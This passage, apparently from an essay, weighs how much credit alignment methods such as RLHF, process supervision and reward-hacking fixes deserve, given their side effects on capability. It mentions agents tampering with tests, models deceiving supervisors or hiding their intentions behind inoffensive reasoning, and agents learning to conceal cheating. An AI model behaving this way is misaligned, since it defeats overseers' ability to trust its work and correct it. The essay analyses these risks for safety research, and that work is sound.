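Suppose a model scores 50 for safety and 50 for capability. One method raises safety to 60 and leaves capability unchanged, so the ratio of safety to capability rises from 1.0 to 1.2. Another raises safety to 65 and capability to 75, and the ratio falls to 0.87. The second method has a large negative tax and the better safety score, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would consider the first a clearer gain. But the ratio can't be taken literally, because it depends on where each scale sets its zero. If every capability score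 were 100 points higher, the second method would raise the ratio from 0.33 to 0.37.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommended making safety features reduce capability less, so that future decision-makers would include more of them. This means lowering a positive tax towards zero. They object once the tax becomes negative and a method makes the system more capable than it would otherwise have been, which is the outcome proposed in the 2024 essay.

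Christiano thought it was unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compared this to opposing a simpler tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. Slowing AI this way might also lead people to underestimate it for longer, then cause a more sudden jump when they found out what it could do. Other critics of the stricter rule said it would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that researchers can work on plenty of important, neglected problems without advancing capability.

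Most alignment researchers seem to reject the strictest version of the rule. The 2024 essay reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, who generally disagreed that nobody should do alignment research with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. As a commenter noted, the statement is so extreme that someone could be very worried about side effects and still disagree with it.

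A newer argument, in Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), gives side effects more weight. Nielsen argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people, for instance by making it easier to engineer a pathogen. This danger remains even if the AI obeys its users. Nielsen points out that nobody would build nuclear bombs if they went off at random. Practical alignment work similarly makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments, so on this view it speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

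Nielsen admired Christiano's willingness to examine his own record but thought he had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten superintelligence. Christiano's estimates don't fully answer this, because they concern one researcher or one product. If 50 projects each brought dangerous AI forward by a week, together they would bring it forward by nearly a year. The argument applies much more strongly to making models helpful and controllable than to safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's biology classifiers also help it sell a powerful model to the public, but they block access to some of the dangerous capabilities Nielsen worries about.

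### Progress towards which kind of alignment?

People who disagree about credit may also mean different things by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals. An AI system has "task reliability" if it does what its developers and users want. It has "social judiciousness" if its use doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, such as addiction or polarisation. It meets the ideal of "takeover avoidance" if it isn't pursuing goals that would lead it to escape human control.

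InstructGPT's success was mostly a gain in task reliability, the kind of alignment customers pay for most readily. That gain doesn't necessarily extend to the other two kinds. For example, a recommendation system that maximises clicks may do exactly what its developers want and still addict its users.

Jha and colleagues argue that a single change can move a model towards one ideal and away from another. Training a model to make up less information makes it more reliable, and it spreads fewer falsehoods. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better, which would help it deceive its supervisors if its goals are bad. Similarly, a model that learns to write inoffensive reasoning may please its users while hiding its intentions.

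These conflicts are plausible, but nobody has shown how large they are. Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities a deceptive model would need. They also accept that some work helps with more than one ideal. Filtering the training data, for example, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability. So the possibility of conflict doesn't justify denying credit to every useful method. A researcher who claims credit should say which ideal the method serves, and ideally test whether it damages the others.

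### Applying the questions to three methods

RLHF clearly reduced some failures that matter. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, and later models learned to refuse requests for serious harm. Companies would almost certainly have adopted RLHF eventually, so the credit for early work depends mostly on what safety researchers did with the extra time. Christiano's account suggests that they got less out of the first few years than he had hoped. But the early work also sped up AI development by perhaps a few weeks, plus an unknown amount through the race that ChatGPT set off. It is reasonable to give the early work some credit, but its overall effect could be either good or bad.

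The case for counting further improvements to RLHF as alignment progress is weaker. Companies now have a strong incentive to make models that people like better, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that they can do this by making a model less aligned. Safety researchers add more by working on faults that raters miss.

Process supervision had almost the opposite result. In the DeepMind study, the model trained on human-written steps reached right answers through faulty reasoning less often, which matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning. It remains untested whether process supervision also prevents manipulation, the failure behind the original safety argument. As a side effect, it improved mathematical performance, but it can't have sped up the development of reasoning models much if developers mostly built them by rewarding final answers, as DeepSeek did.

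DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train a reasoning model, so process supervision doesn't get the credit that comes with commercial success. It is a better subject for safety researchers now than it was in 2023, because companies that get good scores without rewarding individual reasoning steps have little reason to find out whether doing so prevents a dangerous kind of behaviour. Critch's argument from neglect is therefore a reason to test process supervision, even though it is a reason not to work on RLHF today.

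Reducing reward hacking perhaps most clearly addresses a failure that matters, out of the three. Agents that tamper with tests do something their users plainly don't want, and the behavior can spread to other tasks and other agents. Reward hacking also resembles the cases Christiano wanted researchers to study, in which a model seems to know what people want but does something else.

Customers' complaints would prompt much of this work anyway, though. Safety researchers therefore add most by finding the cheating that customers don't notice, and by checking that new training has removed it instead of teaching agents to hide it. The side effects could be considerable, because an agent that does honest work is more useful for almost everything, including building the next generation of AI.
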